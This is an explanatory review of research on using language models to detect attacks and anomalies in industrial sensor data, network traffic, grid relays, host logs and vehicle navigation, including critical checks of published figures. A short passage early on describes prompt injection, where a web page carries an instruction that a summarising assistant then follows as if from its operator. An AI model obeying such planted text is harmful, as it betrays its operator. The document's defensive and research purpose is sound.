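# Language models as detectors of adversarial and manipulated inputs

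## How a language model is used to detect manipulated inputs

Organisations that run networks, factories or online services constantly look for signs of attack in connection records, sensor readings, emails, programs and, more recently, the prompts that people send to AI systems. Software does most of this work, and *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the two usual designs. Signature-based tools match each input against patterns of known attacks, while anomaly-based tools model normal behaviour and flag what departs from it. Either kind is usually a purpose-built detector, meaning that engineers made it for one type of data, such as a set of boosted decision trees for network traffic.

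A large language model is a more general tool, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It can translate, write code or answer questions, depending on its instructions. Researchers have also tried using it for monitoring, by putting the sensor reading or connection record into text and having the model output a verdict. This approach is attractive because a general model may need no new training at each site and can give its reasons in plain language. The value of those verdicts and reasons is disputed.

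### Anomalies, faults and attacks

An anomaly is data that departs from the expected pattern. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a shopper who spends $100 in most weeks and $1,000 in the week of Christmas. They class a $1,000 week in July as a contextual anomaly, because the shopper normally spends that much only at Christmas. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, and a collective anomaly is a group of items that are unusual only in combination. For sequential data, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, define a value xₜ as an anomaly if P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₙ) < ε, meaning that it was very improbable given the values just before it.

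The formula leaves out the cause. The July spending may be the work of a thief, or the shopper may have bought a refrigerator.

A fault is an unintended breakdown, such as a leaking pipe or a stuck sensor, and it can look just like an attack in the data. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020) shows pressure readings from a water distribution testbed during a leak staged as an attack and during a fault that resembled a leak. A statistical detector cannot tell them apart. Of the 19 researchers and plant engineers interviewed for the paper, 18 had either adopted no method for separating attacks from faults or never come across a reasonably robust one. The difference matters because an attack alarm can shut a plant down for hours, while a suspected fault usually brings a maintenance crew and the process keeps running. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability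 of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, later separated faults from attacks with a mathematical model of the system, though only in simulation.

A manipulated input is data that an attacker has altered, forged or written so that a system draws a wrong conclusion from it. One example comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design where researchers stage attacks and record data that many studies use. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) describes SWaT's attack number 30, in which the attackers froze the first tank's level reading at 700 mm and kept the outlet pump running for 20 minutes. They wanted to run the tank low while the controller still received a normal level reading.

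An attacker can also write the input from scratch, as in prompt injection. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for the AI assistant that will summarise it. If the attack works, the assistant follows the instruction as though it came from its operator.

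An adversarial example is a kind of manipulated input that an attacker builds by making small, deliberate changes that cause a particular model to err. One of NIST's cases is a stop sign slightly altered so that a vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign. Attack 30 is not an adversarial example, because it deceived the plant's controller without exploiting a weakness in any learned model. *ConAML* (2020) constructs adversarial examples for the same plant. Its attack adjusts the flow readings until a machine-learning detector passes them, while keeping the differences between the meters' readings within the limits set by the plumbing.

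Some attacks produce no anomaly in the data. In BATADAL, a detection contest on a simulated water network, attackers hid several changes by sending the control room readings from the same hour of normal operation. In a replay attack, the attacker resends a legitimate packet. *Binary Image-Based Intrusion Detection for Operational Technology Networks*, a 2026 study of 11.4 million packets of Modbus, a common industrial protocol, lists replay as a fundamental limit for any detector that judges one packet at a time. Chandola and colleagues note more broadly that attackers adapt until their actions look normal. An anomaly detector will therefore miss some attacks however well it works, and some of the real anomalies it flags will not be attacks.

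### Turning records into text

A language model takes in text, so the first step is to turn numbers or records into text, which is called serialization. The simplest form is a list of names and values. In *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2024) serialized network flows, which are summaries of the packets that pass between two addresses. They wrote each flow as comma-separated pairs of names and values, so a destination port of 80 became "L4 DST PORT: 80".

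Long runs of sensor values need more preparation. In *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?*, Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) first subtract the lowest value from every value, which removes minus signs. Then they round to a fixed number of decimals and drop the decimal point, so that 0.2437, 0.3087, 0.002 and 0.462 become "244,309,2,462". Next they cut the series into overlapping windows short enough for the model. For GPT-3.5 they put a space between digits, because its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) otherwise groups digits in ways that obscure the pattern. Mistral, the other model they tried, did better without the spaces.

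Serialization can also discard information. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) reduce each Modbus packet to six short tokens: its direction, function code, device unit, length, the time since the previous packet, and whether it signals an error. Lengths and times go into coarse buckets, so a 14-byte payload becomes B2 and an 87-millisecond gap becomes B4. The resulting string is compact and easy to quote in an incident record, but it includes only the payload's length, not its contents. If a packet with a true level of 600 mm and one with a forged level of 500 mm match in all six fields, they produce the same string, and no model can tell them apart from it.

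### Turning a language model into a classifier

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here usually "attack" or "harmless". Researchers use language models as classifiers in several ways, which differ in the data they need and the output they produce.

| Method | What it learns from | What training changes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Instructions, on top of the model's general training | Nothing | Text: a label, with a reason on request |
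| Prompt with examples | Instructions and a handful of labelled inputs | Nothing | Text, as above |
| Fine-tuning with a classification head | Many labelled inputs | A new output layer, and usually small added weights in the model | A probability for each class |
| Fine-tuning to write the label | Many labelled inputs | The model's weights, or small additions to them | A label token |
| Probe | The model's activations on labelled inputs | A small separate classifier | A score |

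A prompted classifier is a general model that is instructed to label inputs, with no change to its weights. In *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xu and Ding (2024) reduce the procedure to a template that combines the instructions with the data, a call to the model, and a parser that extracts the label from the reply. Houssel and colleagues asked for only "1" or "0". Kong and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a label, a confidence figure and a one-sentence rationale. The model generates the confidence figure as text. Kong and colleagues did not calibrate it against the model's real error rate or use it to choose the label.

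The prompt can also contain examples, which affect the model only while they are in the prompt and do not change its weights. Zhou and Yu call detection zero-shot when the model receives no labelled series and few-shot when it receives a small number, typically one to five. Kong and colleagues include a few typical normal and critical packets and instruct the model to compare each new packet with them by how many tokens would have to change to make it match. The software does not compute that distance, so the method relies on the model following a rule written in ordinary English, which it may not do.

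A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further on labelled examples of the task. One version replaces the layer that produces text with a new layer, called a classification head. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) uses a head that computes z = Ws + b, where s is the model's vector at the last token, which can reflect everything before it. This gives one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W, b and a small set of weights added inside the model to make the correct class more probable.

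The alternative is to keep the text layer and train the model to write the label. *VRLLM* (2026) places a 0 or a 1 after each serialized record and counts only the error on that final token. *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining Tasks* (2025) also restricts the last prediction to the permitted labels, such as "true" and "false". A written label may be about as accurate as a classification head. Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared strong models of each kind on two collections of patents and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.24 and p = 0.51), though classifying patents is very different from detecting attacks.

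Fine-tuning a model for classification can weaken or remove its ability to explain its decisions. Houssel and colleagues point out that a model with a classification head can no longer give reasons because the part that generated text is gone. *CLSGen* (2026) reports a related problem, in which the quality of a model's text fell as training for classification alone continued.

A probe is a small classifier applied to a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at every layer while processing an input. Adding a probe doesn't change the model. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. Probes require little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed, which is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses them to screen conversations with an AI assistant.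 However, the operator needs access to the model's internals, and the score comes without an explanation.

Prompting can also be combined with probing. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used probes to flag malicious prompts in three open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify it, and gave the probe the activations from the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC by up to about four points on collections of attacks that were not in the probe's training data. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. On two of the models, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as "malicious" and "benign", while on the third the gain was small with either pair.

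### A tank whose level does not move

Suppose a water tank fills through an inlet valve. With the valve open and the outlet pump off, the level should rise by 10 mm a minute. For ten minutes the records, in serialized form, run as follows:

```
minute: 0, inlet valve: open, outlet pump: off, level: 500 mm
minute: 1, inlet valve: open, outlet pump: off, level: 500 mm
minute: 2, inlet valve: open, outlet pump: off, level: 500 mm
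...
minute: 10, inlet valve: open, outlet pump: off, level: 500 mm
```

By minute 10 the level should be 600 mm. Each line is plausible on its own, and only the relation between the valve and the level is wrong. Chandola and colleagues would call this a contextual anomaly, with the valve as the context.

A range check compares each level with a lower and an upper limit, say 200 and 800 mm, and passes all eleven lines. Attackers can exploit such a check. *Attack Rules* (2021) describes an attack on SWaT's first tank that holds the inlet valve open and reports a false level between the two limits. The tank then overfills without raising an alarm for anyone who watches only the level sensor.

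A forecast-based detector predicts the next value and measures how far the reading falls from it. The size of this error depends on what goes into the forecast. If the forecast uses only past levels, and the tank had been filling until minute 0, the first prediction is about 510 mm and the error is 10 mm. After several flat readings, the forecast approaches 500 mm and the error fades. A forecast that includes the valve predicts 510 mm every minute if it starts from each new reported level. Its error stays at 10 mm, so an operator who allows 15 mm for ordinary sensor noise will never get an alarm. If the same forecast is carried forward from the last trusted reading, it is off by 20 mm at minute 2 and by 100 mm at minute 10. A language model may also make the forecast. Alnegheimish and colleagues asked their models for anomalies directly, and also had them continue the series and then measured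 the error.

Engineers can write this relation as a rule in which the change in a tank's level equals the net inflow (inflow minus outflow) multiplied by the elapsed time and divided by the tank's area. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control Systems*, a 2018 study at SWaT, derives a test of this kind for each tank and flags a reading that differs too much from the estimate. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) applies a similar balance to a recorded SWaT attack. The readings broke the rule because the reported level fell by 1 mm a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling.

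A prompted classifier receives the whole text and has no built-in rule about any of it. To reach the right answer for the right reason, it must connect the word "open" with the numbers at the end of the lines, across several lines, using either a filling rate supplied in the prompt or general knowledge that the level in a filling tank rises. It can't detect the manipulation if the operator submits the lines one at a time. The model might also output "attack" merely because the same number appears eleven times. Changing "open" to "closed" on every line would expose this, because the same eleven levels would then be normal for a working tank.

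A correct alarm does not identify the cause. When a level fails to rise after a valve opens, Kravchik and Shabtai say the sensor reading may be false or the sensor faulty. The valve may also have been shut while its status read "open", in which case 500 mm is the true level.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose now that the operator cuts the tank's records into 1,000 ten-minute windows, that an attacker has manipulated 50 of them, and that a detector produces these counts:

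| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged windows that are real attacks, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless windows that the detector wrongly flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks, is only 5%.

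F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is 0.625 here. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector that flagged every window would have perfect recall but an F1 below 0.10. Accuracy penalizes a poor detector far less. This detector classifies about 95.2% of windows correctly, and one that never raised an alarm would classify about 95% correctly. Many studies, including that of Kong and colleagues, also report macro-F1, the simple average of the F1 scores for each class. The harmless class scores 0.97 here, so the macro-F1 is 0.80, well above the F1 for attacks alone.

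If a detector outputs a score, all these figures depend on the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless windows. David and Fomin therefore also report recall at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. In the table, that rate would allow nine false alarms instead of 38.

### Three views of the model's job

Researchers disagree about which part of this work a language model should do. Kong and colleagues argue that it can do the detection itself. They prompted GPT-4o to label Modbus traffic, and it did about as well as detectors trained for the task. They propose passing its alerts to a human analyst. Houssel and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on network flows and concluded that such models are unfit to identify malicious flows and should instead help explain and respond to threats alongside other detectors. A third view is that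 the model works best as one part of a larger system. In *LLM as Detector* (2026), it writes scoring code from a profile of normal data, and the code does the scoring. In *INVARLLM* (2024), it helps extract the physical rules against which a plant's readings are checked.

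## The case for language models as detectors

Purpose-built detectors already score well on public test data. Researchers who prefer language models mostly accept this, but they object to the work each new site requires. Kong and colleagues point out that a trained detector often needs feature engineering, calibration, retraining and labelled traffic from the plant it will protect. That traffic will contain few attacks to label if the plant has rarely been attacked.

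A general language model has learned from manuals, security reports and ordinary writing before anyone connects it to an industrial plant. It can link a Modbus function code to what the command does to a machine. An engineer sets it up by writing instructions and adjusts it by editing them. An operator can check and file the reasons it gives for each alarm.

Pan, Ling and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *TORCHLIGHT*, that a language model can generalise to new attacks from a few examples in its prompt. An attacker can evade a rule that searches for a certain string by writing the string in URL encoding. A trained classifier needs many labelled samples, which is impractical when the targets are cameras, routers and recorders from dozens of makers.

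### Familiar objects in the wrong place

The argument from general knowledge developed in research on robots and self-driving cars. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real incident in which a Tesla drove behind a truck carrying traffic lights that were not in use. The car's software correctly recognised them as traffic lights, and the autopilot disengaged. Other cars have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards.

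Elhafsi and colleagues call a scene like a truck carrying a traffic light a semantic anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of things that are ordinary on their own. Conventional detectors look for images that differ from the training data, or for signs that the vision system is unsure of its answer. They can miss this scene because trucks and traffic lights are both common in the training data and the vision system identified each correctly. People see the problem at once because they know that a traffic light on a truck is cargo. Elhafsi and colleagues expected that a language model would have learned this kind of knowledge from human writing, and so would not need examples of the particular failure.

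In one study, researchers staged scenes in the CARLA driving simulator, with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of short descriptions. The researchers gave the list to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and instructed it to find anything that might make the car behave unsafely. The model flagged 46 of the 50 anomalies (92%), while two conventional detectors flagged 48% and 30%.

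The model also raised many false alarms. It flagged 22% of the moments when nothing was wrong, and 46% of those on ordinary drives past working traffic lights. The conventional detector that caught 48% had almost the same overall false positive rate, 21%, so that comparison is fair, but the other detector's rate was only 7%. The scoring was also lenient, because a single flag at any point while the object was in view counted as a detection.

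Many of the errors came from turning images into text. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced the object detector's output with correct descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false positive rate fell to 8%. General knowledge helped little when the car's vision system misidentified an object. The language model flagged 9% of those errors, while one of the conventional detectors flagged 80% at a similar false positive rate. None of the experiments involved an attacker, although someone could deliberately put a stop sign on a billboard.

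### Telling the model what to look for

A model's knowledge may help much more when the prompt names what to find. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *AD-LLM*, tested this on five collections of text, treating one category in each, such as spam or a news topic, as the anomaly. GPT-4o first received only the names of the normal categories, and in a second run it also received the name of the anomalous one. They compared it with 18 conventional detectors trained only on normal texts. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

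| Collection | GPT-4o, normal categories named | GPT-4o, anomaly named too | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.933 | 0.929 | 0.923 |
| BBC News | 0.957 | 0.992 | 0.973 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.935 | 0.967 | 0.737 |
| N24 News | 0.767 | 0.990 | 0.832 |
| SMS spam | 0.794 | 0.986 | 0.940 |

GPT-4o beat the best trained detector on two of the five collections when its prompt listed only the normal categories, and on all five when the prompt included the name of the anomaly. Detectors trained on normal texts can't use such a hint, so a model that takes instructions has an advantage. The advantage shrinks against a new kind of attack, because the engineer doesn't yet have a name for it to put in the prompt.

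### Attacks written in text

Some attacks consist of words or commands that a language model can read directly. Pan and colleagues looked for such attacks in traffic from Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteer-run relays. The last relay, called the exit, handles the traffic after Tor's own encryption has been removed. The researchers suspected that attackers were using Tor to break into cameras, video recorders and other devices connected directly to the internet, so they ran three exit relays in US cities for a year and collected 26 terabytes of traffic.

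Ordinary filters came first. They discarded traffic to popular websites and hosting companies, among other things, and cut about 60 million server responses to 500,000. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then worked through what was left in five steps:

1. It named any device mentioned in the response.
2. It checked its own answer, because it sometimes took unrelated text for a device name.
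3. It filled in a missing maker or device type from web search results.
4. It decided whether the response really came from the device. A blog post about a Sony camera, for example, did not.
5. It decided whether the exchange was an attack, using a few examples in the prompt.

Pan and colleagues then checked the reported attacks by hand. They found attackers exploiting 45 vulnerabilities and classed 29 of these as zero-days, meaning flaws not yet publicly known. Twenty-five of the 29 received official vulnerability numbers, and the makers had already fixed three of the other four.

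One of the older flaws turned up only twice in the whole year. A classifier trained on labelled samples would have had almost nothing to learn from, which is good support for the argument about rare attacks. However, once Pan and colleagues knew what the attacks looked like, they wrote conventional detection rules to count the attempts.

The study's 93.84% accuracy measures how well the model recognised responses from devices, on 1,040 hand-labelled examples, not how many attacks it missed. The method also can't read encrypted traffic, and it could not detect an attacker who alters data, for example by forging a tank level. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation, which arises because someone watching the traffic doesn't know what the data were before.

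*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) set a similar task for nine models, including the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It used logs from individual computers, which record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they contact. The model first picked out the most suspicious events. Software then gathered everything connected to those events, and the model used the result to describe the attack and list the programs, files and connections involved. In the first step, Sun and colleagues concentrated on events with readable content, such as command lines, because records that hold only addresses and flow types are harder to classify. Network flows, on which GPT-4 failed in the tests by Houssel and colleagues, are mostly records of this harder kind.

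On the easiest family of logs, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a precision of about 0.92 with a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Results were much worse on noisier logs. For one type of machine, average precision across the nine models fell from 0.84 on the easier recordings to 0.24 on the harder ones, and for another it fell from 0.78 to 0.07.

High precision could also come with low recall. On one set of logs, everything GPT-4.1 flagged was malicious, yet its Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.25. This coefficient measures how well verdicts match the true labels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. When there are no false alarms and attacks are very rare, the coefficient is roughly the square root of recall, so GPT-4.1 must have found only about 6% of the malicious items.

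The test made the search easier than it would be in practice. Sun and colleagues used the known times of each attack to cut the logs into windows, each with the attack in the middle and an equally long stretch of normal activity on either side. An analyst watching a live system would not know where to place the windows.

### GPT-4o on industrial traffic

Industrial traffic is harder to present as text, since most of a Modbus packet is codes and numbers. Kong and colleagues tried doing so in April 2026 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two public collections, CIC and LeMay. The attacks in CIC include floods of queries, false data, brute-force writing of values, and replay. The model received only the six tokens described earlier and had to label each packet "normal" or "critical".

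The prompt casts the model as a senior security analyst for a high-voltage grid and tells it to judge by three principles:

- **Impact.** Commands that read a value are generally normal unless they arrive impossibly fast. Commands that write a value or operate a device are rare in a stable grid, so the model should treat unexplained ones as critical.
- **Rhythm.** Machines poll at steady intervals. Very short gaps suggest flooding, and a long silence followed by activity may be a slow, stealthy attack.
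- **Protocol compliance.** Undefined or malformed function codes are critical at once. Error codes usually mean a failing device or somebody scanning for addresses.

Although the prompt includes an instruction not to rely on a fixed list of bad codes, the principles nearly describe the attacks in the data, since a flood produces very short gaps and a brute-force attack produces writes. They serve much the same purpose as naming the anomaly did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The first principle would need rewriting for a plant where operators change settings all day.

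The model also needed some data from each site, though far less than a trained detector would. Kong and colleagues used training traffic to set the boundaries of the length and timing buckets, put typical normal and critical packets in the prompt, and adjusted the list of warning signs for each collection.

Kong and colleagues compared GPT-4o with four trained detectors: LightGBM, which builds boosted decision trees; logistic regression; a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a recent type of neural network; and DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the same strings that GPT-4o received. These are the results on CIC. The last column is this report's calculation from their figures.

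| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Share of attacks these figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.984 | 0.963 | 0.980 | 41% |
| LightGBM | 0.976 | 0.882 | 0.934 | 20% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.933 | 21% |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 0.972 | 0.873 | 0.929 | 21% |
| Logistic regression | 0.967 | 0.861 | 0.921 | 22% |

At first sight, GPT-4o wins with no training on the task. But the figures don't fit together. F1 fixes the number of errors for each attack caught, recall fixes the share of attacks caught, and accuracy fixes the share of all packets that are errors. Together they determine what share of the test packets were attacks:

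share of attacks = (1 − accuracy) × F1 / (2 × recall × (1 − F1))

This gives 41% for GPT-4o and 20 to 22% for the other detectors. Kong and colleagues state that all five ran on the same test packets, so the share should be the same in every row. Rounding error is far too small to explain the gap.

The macro-F1 scores contain a second error. LightGBM's reported macro-F1 of 0.966 would require an F1 of 0.9975 on normal packets, but a detector that is wrong on 2.4% of all packets can't score above 0.988 on normal packets. The scores for the other three trained detectors have the same problem.

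At least some of the published numbers must therefore be wrong, and the paper doesn't include enough information to tell which. GPT-4o's lead in accuracy is larger than the table shows if the recall and F1 figures are right, but there may be no lead if they are wrong. A large lead over DistilBERT would be surprising in any case. Both models receive the same six tokens and have to classify identical strings the same way, so a model trained on labelled strings should come close to the best result those strings allow.

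The numbers also conflict with Kong and colleagues' claim that most of GPT-4o's mistakes are false alarms and that missed attacks are rare. A recall of 0.963 and an F1 of 0.980 imply a precision of about 0.999, so about 97% of the errors were missed attacks. An operator would want to know which account is right, because a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, while a missed attack continues.

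The LeMay results are consistent, and the trained detectors do better on them. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.982 and LightGBM 0.999. Both caught every attack, so all their errors were false alarms, about 178 per 10,000 packets for GPT-4o and 7 for LightGBM. GPT-4o's false positive rate works out to about 3.9%. More than half of the test packets were attacks, a far higher share than would occur in any working plant.

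Together, the two collections suggest that a prompted model can label this traffic well enough to be useful, at least when the prompt describes the likely attacks. But the evidence that it matches a trained detector rests on a table with errors in it. Kong and colleagues also say that sorting traffic into only two classes probably makes the task easier than real monitoring.

Speed and cost also limit where such a detector could run. The median time per packet was 0.91 seconds, and 99% of calls finished within 1.51 seconds, but these figures leave out the longest delays because Kong and colleagues had first discarded calls slower than about 1.6 seconds as outliers. They put the price at $0.42 to $1.42 per 1,000 packets. At those rates, checking 100 packets a second would cost roughly $3,600 to $12,300 a day and need about 90 calls running at any moment. Kong and colleagues suggest that cheaper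 detectors could screen out the obviously harmless traffic first. For each packet it labels, the model also writes a short record of the tokens behind the label, which they audited separately.

### Small models trained on labels

The tests so far used either readable data or a prompt that described what a threat looks like. Raw electrical measurements are not readable, and it is hard to describe in words how a forged current differs from a real one. Researchers who work with such data usually fine-tune a model on labelled examples.

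*Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (Saber, Jafari et al., 2026) uses a language model to detect attacks on the relays that protect large transformers. A relay of this type compares the current entering a transformer with the current leaving it. If the two differ, the relay treats the difference as an internal fault and disconnects the transformer. An attacker who forges the measurements can therefore disconnect a healthy transformer. Each time the relay triggers, the detector classifies the event as a real fault or an attack. If it detects an attack, the system can block the disconnection.

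Saber and colleagues simulated about 50,000 faults and attacks and wrote each as six labelled lists of 32 current readings. They used 80% of the cases for training and the rest for testing. The two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, are small enough to run inside a substation. The table compares them with other trained detectors, first on clean data and then with noise at a thousandth of the signal's power (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels).

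| Detector | Attacks detected, clean data | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 97.62% | 99.84% | 89.61% |
| GPT-2 | 97.06% | 99.80% | 97.82% |
| GRU (a recurrent neural network) | 96.98% | 99.78% | 99.77% |
| Convolutional neural network | 96.48% | 99.74% | 99.73% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 94.85% | 99.62% | 99.39% |

On clean data, DistilBERT performed best and mistook no real faults for attacks. The accuracy figures imply that only about 7% of the test cases, or roughly 700 of 10,000, were attacks, so its lead over the GRU amounts to only four or five attacks in a single training run.

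Noise reversed the order. DistilBERT did worse than a program that called every event a fault, which would have been right about 93% of the time. There were too few attacks for missed attacks to explain all of its errors, so at least 3% of the test cases must have been real faults that DistilBERT labelled as attacks. Each of those errors could have kept a damaged transformer connected. Saber and colleagues expect less noise than this in modern substations with good instruments. DistilBERT's speed is more encouraging. It took 5.4 milliseconds per case, and the relay has two to three cycles of the power supply (33 to 50 milliseconds) to act.

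This result is probably weak evidence about general models. DistilBERT needed tens of thousands of labelled cases, so it lacked the main advantage claimed for them. Its knowledge of language also seems to have mattered little. When Saber and colleagues removed the words that identified each list of readings, detection fell from 97.62% to 94.56%, and it fell to the same figure when they kept the words but changed the order of the lists. They conclude that the models mainly learn numerical relationships between the currents, which the GRU also does. Kong and colleagues, who share three authors with this study, list DistilBERT among the trained baselines against which they compare GPT-4o.

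### Checking a satellite position against the camera

Fine-tuning doesn't always require examples of attacks. In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using only data from normal driving. They used the models, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters, to detect satellite-navigation spoofing, in which an attacker broadcasts false signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position.

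The model receives up to 12 camera frames covering four seconds, and a sentence giving the change in the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate. It classifies the manoeuvre as straight, stopped, turning left or turning right. Ordinary software works out the manoeuvre separately from the car's satellite-derived positions. If the two disagree for long enough, the system raises an alarm, so the model doesn't need to recognise spoofing itself.

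Without fine-tuning, the two models named the right manoeuvre 32% and 23% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. General knowledge of driving was not enough for models of this size. After training on 820 short clips from Tokyo, both transferred well to Tuscaloosa, Alabama, naming the right manoeuvre 95% of the time despite a different camera and traffic on the other side of the road.

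Aldeen and colleagues ran small attack tests, simulating spoofing by editing the recorded positions. Both models detected all 10 false turns and all 20 windows in which a stationary car appeared to move. When the reported position froze while the car kept driving, one model detected the attack in 56 of 60 windows and the other in 53. The study gives no false positive rate for drives without an attack.

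Simpler methods might have done as well. For the frozen position and the false movement, the system detects the attack by comparing the satellite speed with the speed from the car's own sensors, and calls the vision-language model only to confirm a disagreement. The car's turning-rate sensor also measures turning direction. Aldeen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to rank the sensors, and it reached an F1 of 96% at naming manoeuvres without any video, though they report no result for it on the Alabama drives.

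The design also misses a spoofer who shifts the reported position slowly while keeping every turn and stop correct, because the two manoeuvres still match. Aldeen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding lane detection and detailed map matching to catch such attacks.

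## The case for using them to explain, not detect

After their tests on network flows in August 2024, Houssel and colleagues argued for using language models to explain other tools' alerts rather than for detection.

The argument for dividing the work this way has four steps:

1. To detect an attack in numerical records, a system needs a measured standard of what is normal at that site, and a way to weigh many weak signals against it.
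2. A language model learns from text, which supplies neither of these for a particular site.
3. To explain an alert, a system needs to connect features of the traffic with known concepts, such as protocols and types of attack. Text does teach this.
4. A purpose-built detector should therefore make the decision, and the language model should explain it.

### A malicious flow made of ordinary numbers

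*eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why detection is hard. A client connects to port 80, the usual port for web pages, sends 1,247 bytes in 11 packets and receives 2,406 bytes in 10. The flow belongs to an attack, but a visit to a small web page could look much the same. Whether the flow is unusual depends on what this server usually sends, how often this client connects, and how the record's 43 fields combine. Boosted trees can learn such combinations from thousands of labelled flows, but a general model has not been trained on this network's traffic.

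A language model would also struggle to work out the standard from raw traffic. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models from 2024 with 19 exact-answer questions about samples of harmless traffic, which ranged from about 175 to 2,130 packets. The models were fairly reliable at looking up an address, but they often failed to count packets, rank the busiest ports or follow a connection from one packet to the next. The larger models had the same trouble with counting. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, answered 60% of the questions fully correctly when the packets filled half the available space in its prompt, and 39% when they filled all of it.

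However, ordinary software can do this counting, and a flow record already contains the totals. These failures matter for a model that reads raw packets, but much less for one that judges a finished record. Xu and Ding offer the gap between text and other kinds of data as a broader reason for weak results from prompting. They report that researchers now often fine-tune the model to close this gap.

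A general model is more likely to have the knowledge needed for explanation than for detection. For example, many manuals and security articles explain that port 53 carries DNS queries, which look up the numerical address behind a website's name. In the 2024 tests, Llama 3 8B correctly labelled such a query as DNS and its packet sizes as typical. But as Houssel and colleagues concede in the later paper, a simple program could also name the type of traffic. A useful explanation has to connect several features with a particular kind of attack.

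### Near chance on two collections of flows

The 2024 study used two public collections, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 and NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2, which record flows in the same format. Houssel and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from April 2024. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 with KTO and ORPO, two methods that train a model to favour acceptable answers over unacceptable ones. The table gives average precision and recall, with harmless and malicious flows weighted equally as classes, so guessing scores about 50% on each measure.

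| Model | UNSW: precision | UNSW: recall | CIC: precision | CIC: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 50.9% | 53.5% | 50.3% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 48.6% | 40.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, KTO on 50,000 examples | 55.2% | 51.7% | 55.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, ORPO on 50,000 examples | 52.0% | 43.5% | 53.6% | 51.6% |

Llama 3's 40.6% is worse than chance. Reversing all its verdicts would have raised the figure to 59.4%, above GPT-4's. Its output contained some information about the attacks, but the model associated the wrong features with them.

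The paper quotes earlier results for purpose-built detectors on the UNSW collection, with F1 scores of 92.2% for a random forest, 92.8% for a recurrent neural network and 97.8% for a network designed to transfer between sites. These scores weight each class by its size, so they are not comparable with the figures in the table. If 95% of flows were harmless, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a weighted F1 of about 93%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed poorly regardless of this comparison, but the scores don't show how far they trail the purpose-built detectors.

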